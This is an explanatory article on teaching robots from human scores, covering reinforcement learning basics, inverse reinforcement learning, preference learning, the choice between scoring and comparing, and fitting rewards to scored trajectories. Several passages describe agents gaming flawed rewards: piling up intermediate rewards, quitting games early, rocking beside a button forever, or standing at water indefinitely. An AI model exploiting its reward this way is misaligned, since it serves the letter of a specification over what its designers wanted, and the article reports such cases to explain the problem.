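# Teaching robots with human ratings: reward learning from scalar feedback

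## What does it mean to teach a robot with scores?

In teaching by scores, a person watches what a robot does and gives each piece of behaviour a number. A learning algorithm then uses the numbers to change how the robot behaves. The person, called the rater, does not have to program anything or even be able to do the task. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical signal of success. A score, also called scalar feedback, is a number from a scale with more than two values, such as 0 to 10 or one to five stars. A rating of only good or bad is called binary feedback.

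In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) gave a humanoid robot with a seven-jointed arm the task of reaching a green button and pressing it. They filmed the arm, cut the film into three-second clips that each show one move, and asked 90 online workers to judge the clips. Half of the workers chose "good" or "bad", and the other half picked a number from 0 to 10. A rater in the second half might give an 8 when the gripper slides towards the button, a 3 when it drifts to the left, and a 0 when it comes down on bare table.

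### The arm as a reinforcement learning problem

A state describes the robot's situation at one moment. For the arm, it consists of the positions of the gripper and the button, and Yu and colleagues divided the possibilities into 700 states. An action is a move the robot can make, here left, right, forward, backward or down. Each move covers roughly four to five centimetres, because the arm's control is a little noisy. A policy is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state. It can be fixed ("forward whenever the button is ahead") or probabilistic ("forward eight times in ten, otherwise down"). A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory.

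A reward function assigns a number to each state and action. The researchers wrote one by hand for the arm. It gives 0.4 to 0.5 for a move towards the button, −0.4 to −0.5 for a move away from it, 10 for a correct press, and −1 for coming down in the wrong place. They only partly trained the arm on these rewards, so the clips show three successful runs and three failures.

The next reward alone is a poor guide to a good move, since a move can pay little now and make a large reward possible two moves later. Reinforcement learning therefore works with the return, which is the sum of the rewards along a stretch of behaviour, with later rewards usually weighted less. The discount factor, a number γ from 0 to 1, sets the weights:

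return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Suppose the gripper starts two moves from the button, goes straight there and presses it, for rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 10. With γ = 0.9 the return is 0.5 + 0.45 + 8.1 = 9.05. With γ = 1 it is 11. With γ = 0 it is 0.5, because every reward after the first is multiplied by zero, including the 10 for the press. Knox and Stone (2014) call γ = 0 fully myopic in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, and note that people who write rewards by hand rarely set γ below 0.9.

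Two more quantities measure how good a situation or a move is. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return from that state onwards if the robot follows its current policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the average return if the robot first takes action a and follows the policy after that. The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A gripper is one move short of the button. Its policy goes forward 80% of the time, after which it always presses the button. The other 20% of the time it comes down too early, which gives a reward of −1 and, to simplify the example, ends the run. With γ = 0.9, going forward is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5 and coming down is worth −1, so the value of the state is 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7.4. Going forward has an advantage of 2.1, and coming down has one of −8.4. If the arm is then trained until it always goes forward, the value of the state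 rises to 9.5 and the advantage of going forward falls to zero, although the move is still worth 9.5. A rater's score of 8 could reflect either the move's value or its advantage, and learning algorithms differ in which one they assume.

Given a reward function, a reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The arm in the clips uses Q-learning, which estimates the action values. In its simplest form, Q-learning keeps one entry for each pair of state and action, 3,500 for the arm. After each move, it shifts that move's entry part of the way, say 30 percent, towards the reward just received plus γ times the largest entry in the new state. If all entries start at zero, the first correct press raises the entry for pressing to 3 and the second raises it to 5.1. If the arm steps forward to the spot above the button between these two presses, and the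 entry for that step is still zero, the entry rises to 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.9 × 3) = 0.96. Over many runs, the value of the press spreads back to earlier moves, until the arm can pick the best move in each state by looking up the largest entry.

### Why somebody has to supply the reward

Somebody has to write these rewards or provide a substitute. This is easy enough for the button, because a camera on the robot's head locates it and a program can measure the distance. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as harder cases. The reward for these tasks would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which.

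A rough approximation can produce badly wrong behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases in which agents piled up intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, or quit a game early to escape negative ones. The arm would have the same problem if we removed the penalty for moving away from the button and set γ to 0.99. It would then get a return of about 25 by rocking back and forth beside the button forever, earning 0.5 on every second move, but only 10.4 by stepping up and pressing it.

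Scores shift the work from the programmer to the rater, who only has to recognise good behaviour. But the scores must still be converted into rewards an algorithm can use, and most of the technical work on scalar feedback deals with this conversion. The hand-written rewards for the arm are negative for bad moves, whereas a scale from 0 to 10 has no negative numbers, and each rater decides for herself which scores mean "bad". Yu and colleagues add that raters may not see the step from 3 to 5 as equal to the step from 5 to 7.

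Inverse reinforcement learning is an older way to avoid writing a reward function. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy given a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from evidence about what a person wants. Classically, that evidence is a set of demonstrations. Somebody steers the arm to the button a few times, and the algorithm searches for reward functions under which those moves would have been good choices. More than one reward function usually fits the same demonstrations. As Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, standard reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the inferred reward. The method can also infer rewards from other evidence. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) describe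 a formalism by Jeon and colleagues that treats demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and direct rewards all as choices the person made from a set of options.

Preference learning infers the reward from judgements about behaviours, most often from which of two is better. The rater watches two clips of the arm and picks one. The learner fits a reward model, a learned function that predicts the person's judgement and stands in for it during training. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

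P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards the model assigns to the two clips. If the totals are 2 and 1, the model predicts that the rater will choose the first clip 73 percent of the time. If the totals are equal, it predicts an even split. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made.

### What a rater can attach a number to

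Raters have given numbers to robot behaviour in at least five ways, which differ in how much behaviour one number covers.

- A score after each action. This is the set-up of the button study, with one three-second clip and one click per move.
- A score for a segment, a few seconds with several moves in it. The scale can be coarse: in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) people sort behaviour into a handful of rating classes, and the experiments suggest that both too few and too many classes can hurt.
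- A score for a whole trajectory. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) used this form on a simulated button-pressing task, where about three hundred scores from real users were enough to train a good policy. The screen showed four trajectories that the user had already scored, as a reminder of what a 4 or a 7 had meant so far, and users could revise the old scores.
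- A continuous signal while the robot moves. In reward sketching, a technique from Cabi and colleagues, the person keeps indicating how far the robot has got towards its goal.
- A slider between two behaviours. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two robot trajectories and had them place a slider between −1 and 1. Either end means a strong preference for one of the two, and 0 means no preference.

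The slider is a comparison that also records how strong the preference is. With only three positions, it is an ordinary choice with a neutral option. Progress also differs slightly from quality. An arm that nearly reaches the button and then knocks something over has made a lot of progress but moved badly. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) had separate groups watch the same robot demonstrations, one reporting progress and the other giving scores from 0 to 100, and found that the progress reports contained information the scores lacked.

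How much behaviour each score covers determines whether the rater or the learner has to find the bad moves. If the rater scores every move in a run of twenty, she identifies the bad move herself. If she gives the whole run a single 4, the learner has to find the bad move by comparing many runs. But giving one score takes her less time than giving twenty, and a rater who has seen the whole run knows how it ended.

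### Two uses for the same number

A learner can fit a reward function to the scores and then train a policy on the fitted function. In each round of training, the robot produces behaviour, the rater scores some of it, the algorithm refits the reward model, and reinforcement learning improves the policy against the new model. Kaufmann and colleagues list the practical benefits: ordinary supervised learning can fit the model, engineers can test the model separately from the robot, and the robot can keep practising on behaviour that nobody has scored. The last benefit matters most when practice takes thousands of hours. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that scores can define a task this way with no other source of reward, but that the numbers people give are usually not the ones the algorithm would need.

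Alternatively, each score can change the policy directly. If the rater gives a step forward an 8, the algorithm makes that step more likely in that state. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) introduced COACH, an algorithm that uses the person's feedback in place of the advantage in the policy update. The robot doesn't need an accurate reward model first, but it learns only while somebody is giving feedback.

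TAMER, introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), falls between the two uses. It learns a model of the rater's feedback, but then takes whichever action the model predicts will score best, without summing future rewards.

### From a chat room to reward models

*Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes one of the first systems to learn from many people's rewards, a software agent of the same name in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. Users could reward or punish Cobot with typed commands, and hugs and spanks counted as weaker signals. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions unprompted, and 254 users sent 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every twenty actions. Cobot learned the preferences of the users who had clear ones.

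*Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2005) applied the idea to a simulated robot called Sophie. Eighteen people taught her to bake a cake by dragging a mouse to set a reward from −1 to 1. Both systems used the human signal as an ordinary reward in standard reinforcement learning. TAMER (2009) instead modelled the human feedback itself, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it among the first papers with an approach close to the modern one.

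The modern approach took shape in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained neural-network reward models on human comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. Their raters judged less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of judgements was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Pairwise comparison is now so common that, as Metz and colleagues observe, many people take "human feedback" in this field to mean only preferences. The 2017 team had considered absolute scores but asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give in some domains and they proved just as useful for learning what people wanted.

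## How do scores differ from demonstrations, comparisons and hand-written rewards?

Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup of water to a table, and its reward for a trip depends on progress (the fraction of the way it gets) and spilling (the fraction of the water it loses).

reward = w₁ · progress + w₂ · spilling

The robot's owner has a sense of how much progress and spilling each matter to her, but the robot does not know the corresponding weights, w₁ and w₂. It can make three trips, each described by a pair of values (progress, spilling). In trip A, it reaches the table and spills nothing, which gives (1, 0). In trip B, it reaches the table with an empty cup, which gives (1, 1). In trip C, it stops halfway with the cup still full, which gives (0.5, 0).

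The owner could perform the task herself, say which of two trips she prefers, score each trip, or write down the weights.

| Method | What the robot learns | What the person must be able to do | Behaviour it covers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | This behaviour is at least as good as the alternatives | Perform the task well, often by remote control | The expert's | Many reward functions fit; clumsy demonstrations mislead |
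| Comparison | Which of two behaviours is better | Recognise the better one | The robot's own | Little information per answer; no absolute level |
| Score | How good a behaviour is on the rater's scale | Recognise quality and use a scale steadily | The robot's own | Raters shift, stretch or bend the scale |
| Hand-written reward | A number for every state | Write code and foresee what maximising the sum leads to | Every state, even those the designer never imagined | Loopholes and forgotten cases |

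### Why many reward functions fit one demonstration

The owner takes the controls and performs trip A. If A is the best of the three trips, its reward must be at least as high as B's, so w₁ ≥ w₁ + w₂ and therefore w₂ ≤ 0. Its reward must also be at least as high as C's, so w₁ ≥ 0.5w₁ and therefore w₁ ≥ 0. The robot can't conclude anything more from the demonstration, which fits weights of 8 and −5, but also 8 and −0.01, or 0 and 0.

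This matters when the situation changes. On a bumpy floor, the robot may have to choose between arriving with an empty cup (B) and stopping halfway (C). With weights of 8 and −5, B earns 3 and C earns 4, so the robot stops. With weights of 8 and −0.01, B earns more than C, so the robot drives on and spills everything.

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) works out the general case. A policy is optimal if, in every state, no other action has a higher action value than the one the policy picks. This gives one inequality for each state and alternative action, and any reward function that satisfies them all explains the behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them because it makes every policy optimal (*Learning from humans*, The Gradient). Ng and Russell therefore choose the reward function that separates the observed policy most clearly from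 the alternatives. This rule is a heuristic, and the demonstration provides no evidence for the selected reward function over the other candidates.

For some purposes, the robot doesn't need the right reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward function but still performs almost as well as the expert, as measured by that function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) computed a probability distribution over possible reward functions rather than choosing one.

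*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that some ambiguity can remain even after unlimited feedback in a single environment. For example, if the owner only tests the robot with an empty cup, nothing spills, and no amount of feedback reveals w₂.

Demonstrating also takes skill. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that demonstrations are close to the best possible. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, explains that they rarely are, because remote control is awkward, a robot can have many joints to coordinate, and people have cognitive limits. Suppose the owner is clumsy with the joystick and performs trip B. Treating trip B as the best choice implies that w₁ + w₂ ≥ w₁, so w₂ ≥ 0 and spilling does no harm. If she had watched the robot make the same trip instead, she could have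 given it a low score.

Demonstrations also cover only the situations an expert gets into. A careful person never tips the cup, so the robot never sees how to recover when one tips. Comparisons and scores cover the robot's own behaviour, including its mistakes. But the owner can only judge what the robot already does. If it never gets near the table, her feedback contains no example of success.

### What comparisons add

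Now the owner watches the robot and ranks the trips A, C, B, from best to worst. Preferring C to B means that 0.5w₁ > w₁ + w₂, so w₂ < −0.5w₁. This rules out the weights 8 and −0.01. It leaves 8 and −5, but also 8 and −7 or 8 and −400.

People sometimes contradict themselves, so reward-learning methods usually replace the strict inequality with the Bradley-Terry model. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the total rewards in the model's formula by a number, β, that represents how reliably a person's choices follow the reward. When β = 0, both choices are equally likely. As β grows, the person almost always picks the trip with the higher reward, and the model approaches the inequality above. With weights of 8 and −5 and β = 1, C earns one point more than B, so the predicted chance that the owner chooses C over B is again 73 percent.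 A earns five points more than B, so the predicted chance that the owner chooses A over B is 99.3 percent.

Training infers the weights from the owner's choices. Suppose the reward model starts with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Then B's reward is 1 and C's is 0.5, so the predicted chance that the owner picks C is 38 percent. She picks C. The algorithm then changes the weights to make her choice more likely, with a larger change the less likely that choice was predicted to be. The difference between C and B in progress and spilling is (−0.5, −1). With a step size of 1, the weights change by 1 − 0.38 = 0.62 times this difference and become 0.69 and −0.62. The predicted chance of C rises to 57 percent.

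The prediction depends only on the gap between the two totals. Adding 2 to every total leaves the prediction unchanged, so comparisons cannot show whether the robot's behaviour is good or bad overall. We can estimate the size of a gap only from how often people choose each option. With β = 1, a split of 73 to 27 means a gap of one point. If everybody always prefers A to B, we can tell that the gap is large but not how large.

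### What scores add, and what a bent scale does to them

The owner scores the trips 8, 3 and 4. Trip A gives w₁ = 8. Trip B gives w₁ + w₂ = 3, so w₂ = −5. Trip C is a check, since half of 8 is 4.

The robot can now decide cases that the ranking left open. Suppose trip D reaches the table but spills 70 percent of the water. With weights of 8 and −5, D is worth 8 − 3.5 = 4.5, slightly more than stopping halfway. Weights of 8 and −7 fit the ranking equally well, but they make D worth only 3.1, so stopping would be better.

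This precision depends on the rater using a linear scale, where a step from 3 to 4 means as much to her as a step from 7 to 8. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) considers a rater whose average rating is the square of the true reward, with both between 0 and 1. She marks down low rewards proportionally much more than high ones. On a scale from 0 to 10, she would score true values of 8, 3 and 4 as 6.4, 0.9 and 1.6.

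The scores still rank the trips correctly, but no single pair of weights fits them all. Trip A implies that w₁ = 6.4, while trip C implies that w₁ = 3.2. The least-squares fit is w₁ = 5.76 and w₂ = −4.86. Under these weights trip C is worth 2.88 and trip D only 2.36, so the robot stops halfway when the owner would have wanted it to go on.

A shifted scale does less damage. A rater who adds two points to every score would give the trips 10, 5 and 6. If the learner adds a constant to its formula, it recovers 8 and −5 exactly. But it then has three unknowns and three scores, so any three scores will fit perfectly, including those of the rater who squares her judgements. Detecting a nonlinear scale like hers requires scores from more than three trips.

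### What goes wrong when people write the reward

If the owner writes the weights herself, she has to foresee what the robot will do to maximise their sum. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people trained in reinforcement learning manage this. The 30 participants, mostly graduate students, had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was meant to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

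In the easiest layouts, with food and water in neighbouring corners, 83 percent of participants submitted reward functions that led to the right behaviour. When food and water were in opposite corners, only 47 percent did. The rest had written reward functions whose best policy was not the one they wanted.

The main cause was that people judged each state by itself. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. These rewards rank the four conditions sensibly, but they add up over time. The best policy is therefore to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 on most steps without risking a thirsty walk back from the food. Eighty-three percent of the participants reasoned about single states in this way, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate. The learning algorithm is not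 at fault in such a case. DeepMind (2020) likewise traces loopholes in general to the way people specify the task.

Booth and colleagues also looked at 22 participants who had tried several reward functions by trial and error and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen had discarded a reward function that did much better with at least one standard algorithm than the one they submitted. A reward function can also work with one setting of the learning algorithm and fail with another. In simulations, training with the same four reward values produced an average total of 87,000 to 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 with 0.99.

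The study covers a single simple task, so the percentages may not carry over to robots. But designing rewards by trial and error is widespread. In a separate survey by the same team, 92 percent of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward function this way. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) still describes this as common practice.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

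In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the robot treats a hand-written reward as evidence of what the designer wants instead of taking it literally. The method assumes that the designer chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind, and that it may be a poor guide to what she wants in other environments.

1. It works out how it would behave under the written reward in the training environment, and records the average features of that behaviour (in the cup example, progress and spilling).
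2. It assigns a probability to each candidate for the true weights. A candidate w is likely if the recorded behaviour does well under w, compared with the behaviour that other written rewards would have produced. In symbols, the probability is proportional to exp(β·w·φ)/Z(w) times the candidate's prior probability, where φ stands for the recorded features, β for how good a designer the person is, and Z(w) for the comparison with other rewards.
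3. It draws a sample of likely candidates and picks the plan that does best under the worst of them.

Suppose the owner has tested her robot only with an empty cup and writes w₁ = 8 and w₂ = 0. With an empty cup, every value of w₂ leads to the same behaviour, so the robot treats w₂ as unknown. When it first carries a full cup, it plans for the worst likely value of w₂ and takes care not to spill.

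Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on simulated maps of dirt and grass. The designer had not thought of lava, which covered 5 percent of the test maps. Robots that inferred the designer's intent drove into the lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. The method worked less well when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find a weighted sum of its raw sensor readings that matched behaviour planned from those labels. This is harder than when the written reward is itself such a sum.

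This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. The method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It also assumes that designers' mistakes are random, but participants in the grid-world study made a systematic one. Still, many of their rewards worked in easy layouts and failed in hard ones, which fits the idea that a written reward is reliable only where its designer checked it. A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and combines these rewards as independent pieces of evidence.

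### Is it better to score or to compare?

In theory, scores should always be more informative than comparisons, because a score from 0 to 10 has eleven possible values and a comparison has only two. Two scores also show which is higher, so scores seem to contain all the information that comparisons do.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, found that this argument fails for people. They ran seven tasks with 100 online workers each, such as estimating the areas of circles or the distances between American cities. Each worker either gave numerical estimates or said which of two items was larger. The researchers then converted the estimates into comparisons and counted the errors. Direct comparisons had fewer errors in all seven tasks. The error rates were 6 percent for direct comparisons and 18 percent for converted estimates on circles, 17 and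 46 on distances, and 29 and 31 on advertising taglines, which have no right answer, so "error" there means disagreement between workers. Comparing was also faster in every task, taking 98 seconds instead of 181 for circles and 144 instead of 525 for counting spelling mistakes. People evidently don't compare two things by scoring each and checking which number is higher.

A comparison still contains less information than a score, so fewer errors per answer do not settle the matter. Shah and colleagues therefore modelled both kinds of answer as true quality plus random noise. For d items and n answers, the average squared error per item is

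scores: d·σ_c²/n

comparisons: at most (5/κ²)·d·σ_o²/n

Here σ_c² and σ_o² are the noise variances of scores and comparisons, and κ depends on how widely the items differ relative to the noise. As answers accumulate, both errors shrink in the same way, so the better method depends on the noise and the range of quality, not on the number of items or answers.

The theorem is little help in finding the exact threshold. Since κ is never above 1/4, the factor 5/κ² is at least 80, and the formula guarantees that comparisons do better only if the noise variance of scores is more than 80 times that of comparisons. The practical advice is more useful. It is to collect a few answers of both kinds on items of known quality and measure the noise. With answers from five workers at a time, comparisons gave much better estimates of city distances (a squared error of 0.168, against 0.330 for scores). For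 spelling mistakes, scores had a slightly lower error (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference was negligible next to the variation between runs.

None of these tasks involved a robot, and most had a right answer, whereas the quality of a movement is partly a matter of taste. A later analysis of the same data, *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), found the clearest differences between direct comparisons and scores converted into comparisons in the more subjective tasks. This suggests that the choice between asking for scores and asking for comparisons matters for robots too, but it doesn't show which is better.

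Comparisons also remove the effect of a rater's personal scale. If a generous rater scores the three trips 10, 5 and 6 and a strict one scores them 6, 1 and 2, they still agree on every comparison. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later version of the theory, adds that a rater's own bias can drift over time. How much real raters differ and drift has to be measured.

Ji and colleagues asked when comparisons have a provable advantage. They studied a simpler setting than robot control, in which the learner picks one action in each situation and no decision affects the next. The learner trains on a fixed set of past answers and uses ratings directly as rewards.

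If each rating is the square of the true reward while comparisons stay undistorted, the learner improves faster with comparisons. The gap between the learned policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with n comparisons, but no faster than 1/n^(1/4) with n ratings. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many comparisons or at least sixteen times as many ratings. Squaring makes poor actions hard to tell apart, since rewards of 0 and 0.1 become ratings of 0 and 0.01.

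The advantage disappears if the same distortion affects the comparisons. In an example with two actions, ratings then need fewer answers whenever their noise variance is at most 4. Rewards in this example lie between 0 and 1, so ratings with that variance are very noisy, with a standard deviation equivalent to 20 points on a scale from 0 to 10. But comparisons are noisy in this example too, because with rewards this close together and β = 1, people in the Bradley-Terry model choose the better action at most 73 percent of the time, however obvious the choice.

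The dispute therefore depends on whether people distort comparisons less than scores. Ji and colleagues think they do, because comparison-based methods have worked so well in practice. The error rates that Shah and colleagues measured are better evidence, since success in practice supports the claim only indirectly.

The argument for scores is that they capture information comparisons leave out. Kharyal and colleagues point out that a person comparing two bad behaviours can only call them equal, not say that both are bad. They also propose a compromise: collect ratings but fit the reward model only to their order. The scale then no longer has to be linear, but the learner loses the strength of each judgement. In the cup example, it would again know only that w₁ is positive and w₂ is below −0.5w₁. By contrast, the slider of Wilde and colleagues records strength but no absolute level.

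### Learning from several kinds of feedback at once

A learner can also combine these sources. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives them a common formula, in which the probability of a piece of feedback grows with exp(β·R), where R is the reward of the behaviour the feedback stands for. The paper treats a demonstration as a choice among all possible behaviours, a correction as a choice of the corrected movement over the original, and switching the robot off as a choice of standing still over carrying on. The learner multiplies the probabilities from all the feedback it has received. The decision to switch the robot off rather than correct it is also evidence about what the person wants.

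Larian and colleagues used this approach to compare how far each kind of feedback narrows down the reward, assuming a person who never errs. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed it most, because each one rules out many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best, because they can rank any two behaviours, including bad ones that no expert would show. The researchers' teaching algorithm picks environments that reveal different parts of the reward, then the feedback to give in each. The resulting rewards worked better in new environments than those from feedback spread evenly. The analysis does not include scores.

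In 2025 experiments, Metz and colleagues trained reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a value for a whole group of similar states and actions) and comparisons between descriptions. They used ten simulated environments, including walking robots, an arm that sweeps an object into place, and highway driving. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons in many environments. The two kinds based on descriptions generally did best, although they would be hard to collect from real people.

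These results probably overstate how well ratings work. The simulated rater divided the range of true returns into ten equal steps, so its scale was linear and never drifted. When the researchers added noise, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions.

Combining all six kinds of feedback had mixed results. Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of the six reward models and trained a policy on the average. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, this policy did as well as the one trained on the best single kind of feedback. In Walker2d, a simulated walker, it did no better than the policies trained on single kinds did on average. Early tests suggested that a well-chosen subset works better than all six together.

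## How is a reward function inferred from scores of whole behaviours?

The robot in the cup example could solve for its two weights because each score was a sum of rewards. The same approach works for longer behaviour. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, model the score of a trajectory as its return under the rater's hidden reward function, plus noise:

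score = w·ψ + noise

Here ψ lists how much of each feature the trajectory contains, with later steps discounted, and w lists the reward for one unit of each feature. The noise covers the rater's inconsistency and bias, and rounding on a coarse scale. Linear regression finds the weights that best fit the actual scores, usually by minimising the sum of squared errors.

Suppose a robot crosses a landscape of road squares and tree squares, with γ = 1. A rater gives 20 to a route over three road squares and one tree square, and −20 to a route over one road square and three tree squares. If r is the reward for a road square and t is the reward for a tree square, then 3r + t = 20 and r + 3t = −20, so r = 10 and t = −10. The rater scored only whole routes, but the robot now has a reward for each kind of square and can plan a route it has never tried.

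The method goes back to 2013 work on dialogue systems by El Asri and two co-authors. El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016) later proved guarantees for a least-squares version in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The scored behaviour can come from any policy, good or bad, so an expert can score old logs from a system already in use.

### Spreading one score over many steps

Suppose the reward model has a separate entry for each of the four moves in a run, all starting at zero, and the rater gives the run an 8. Each entry adds equally to the predicted total, so training raises all four equally until each move is worth 2. A second run has the same first three moves but a different last one, and scores 2. The totals differ by 6, so the first run's last move must be worth 6 more than the second run's. These two scores do not determine how much the three shared moves are worth, so the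 model needs scores from further runs that combine them differently.

This fails if the features always occur in the same proportion. If every route has three squares of road for each square of trees, rewards of 10 for road and −10 for trees fit the scores, but so do 6.67 and 0. In general, inferring the rewards for k features requires at least k trajectories whose feature counts are not linear combinations of one another. With fewer trajectories, Burchfiel and colleagues use LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. It gives a definite answer, but it depends on the assumption that few features matter.

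The method also fails if the score isn't a sum of rewards. Suppose a rater judges average quality and gives 10 to a route over three squares of road and 10 to a route over six. No single reward per square fits both scores. The least-squares answer is 2, which predicts scores of 6 and 12. More data of this kind will not help, because the model wrongly assumes that the rater adds up the rewards.

### Early tests with few scores

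Burchfiel and colleagues tested regression on a satellite photograph divided into 1,350 squares. They assigned rewards by hand, from 10 for road to −10 for trees, and a program scored random routes and added errors to the scores. They then let a robot plan with the inferred reward and measured its performance as a fraction of the best possible.

With five terrain features and scores off by up to 100 percent, nine routes gave almost 0.8. With 30 routes and scores rounded to five levels, the average was above 0.8. LASSO passed 0.88 with 30 error-free scores, despite having to choose among about 63,000 image features. These fractions make the results look better than they are, because the researchers shifted the rewards so that the worst square counted as 0, and only a robot that never left the worst terrain would have got 0. The simulated errors were also as likely to be positive as negative,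 so they tended to cancel out, which a real rater's bias may not do.

The paper also bounds how far the robot's policy can fall short of the best one. If no score is off by more than δ and the regression misses no score by more than ε, the shortfall is at most 2(δ + ε), or 3 points when δ = 1 and ε = 0.5. The bound assumes that the average features of both policies lie within the range of the scored trajectories. This may not hold if the robot has so far produced only bad runs.

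Ideally, the robot would produce the most informative runs for the rater. But Burchfiel and colleagues proved that finding a policy with a chosen mix of features is strongly NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) had already used a simpler approach in *Active Reward Learning*, in which the robot picks from the runs it has made and asks for a score only when its reward model is uncertain.

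Their reward model is a Gaussian process, a regression method that predicts a score from the scores of similar outcomes and also estimates its own uncertainty. The uncertainty grows with the distance from anything the rater has scored. The robot asks for a rating only if

σ(o)/√β > λ

where σ(o) is the uncertainty about outcome o, √β is the typical error in a rating, and λ is a threshold. If ratings are typically off by 50 points and λ = 3, the robot asks only when its uncertainty exceeds 150 points. In a simulated reaching task, raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of questions with a moderate loss of performance.

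Daniel and colleagues then taught a five-fingered robot hand to pick up a heavy cardboard box. An expert rated grasps from −1000 to 1000, and the model predicted these ratings from the forces at the fingertips. In each of three trials, the robot made 150 grasps and learned a good one, using 6, 12 and 27 ratings respectively. A thumb joint broke during the third trial, and the robot requested more ratings as it searched for a different grasp. With a hand-written reward for total finger force, the robot also learned to lift the box but did not keep it level. Using only the ratings from the first trial, the robot then learned to grasp a wooden pestle.

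In this method, the learner predicts one score for the whole grasp, without dividing it among steps, and adjusts the 15 joint settings that produce the grasp. That suits a short movement with a clear outcome, but it gives no per-move reward that a planner could reuse elsewhere. A follow-up, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015), introduced a new rule for choosing questions and tested it on a real robot that swings up a pendulum.

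### Sorting behaviour into classes

Regression assumes that equal differences in score mean equal differences in reward, so a rater who uses the scale unevenly distorts the fitted weights. A learner can instead treat the scores as ordered classes, such as "bad", "ok" and "good". White and colleagues train a neural-network reward model this way in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*.

1. The model predicts a reward for each step of a clip and adds up the discounted rewards. The algorithm rescales these returns so that the lowest among the rated clips is 0 and the highest is 1.
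2. The algorithm places boundaries between the classes so that each contains as many predicted returns as the rater put clips in it. If she called five clips bad, three ok and two good, one boundary lies halfway between the fifth and sixth lowest returns, and the other halfway between the eighth and ninth.
3. It computes how likely the rater is to choose each class. For a clip with rescaled return R and a class i with boundaries Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁, the probability is proportional to exp(−k·(R − Bᵢ)·(R − Bᵢ₊₁)). The class whose boundaries enclose R gets the highest probability, and k sets how sharply the probabilities differ.
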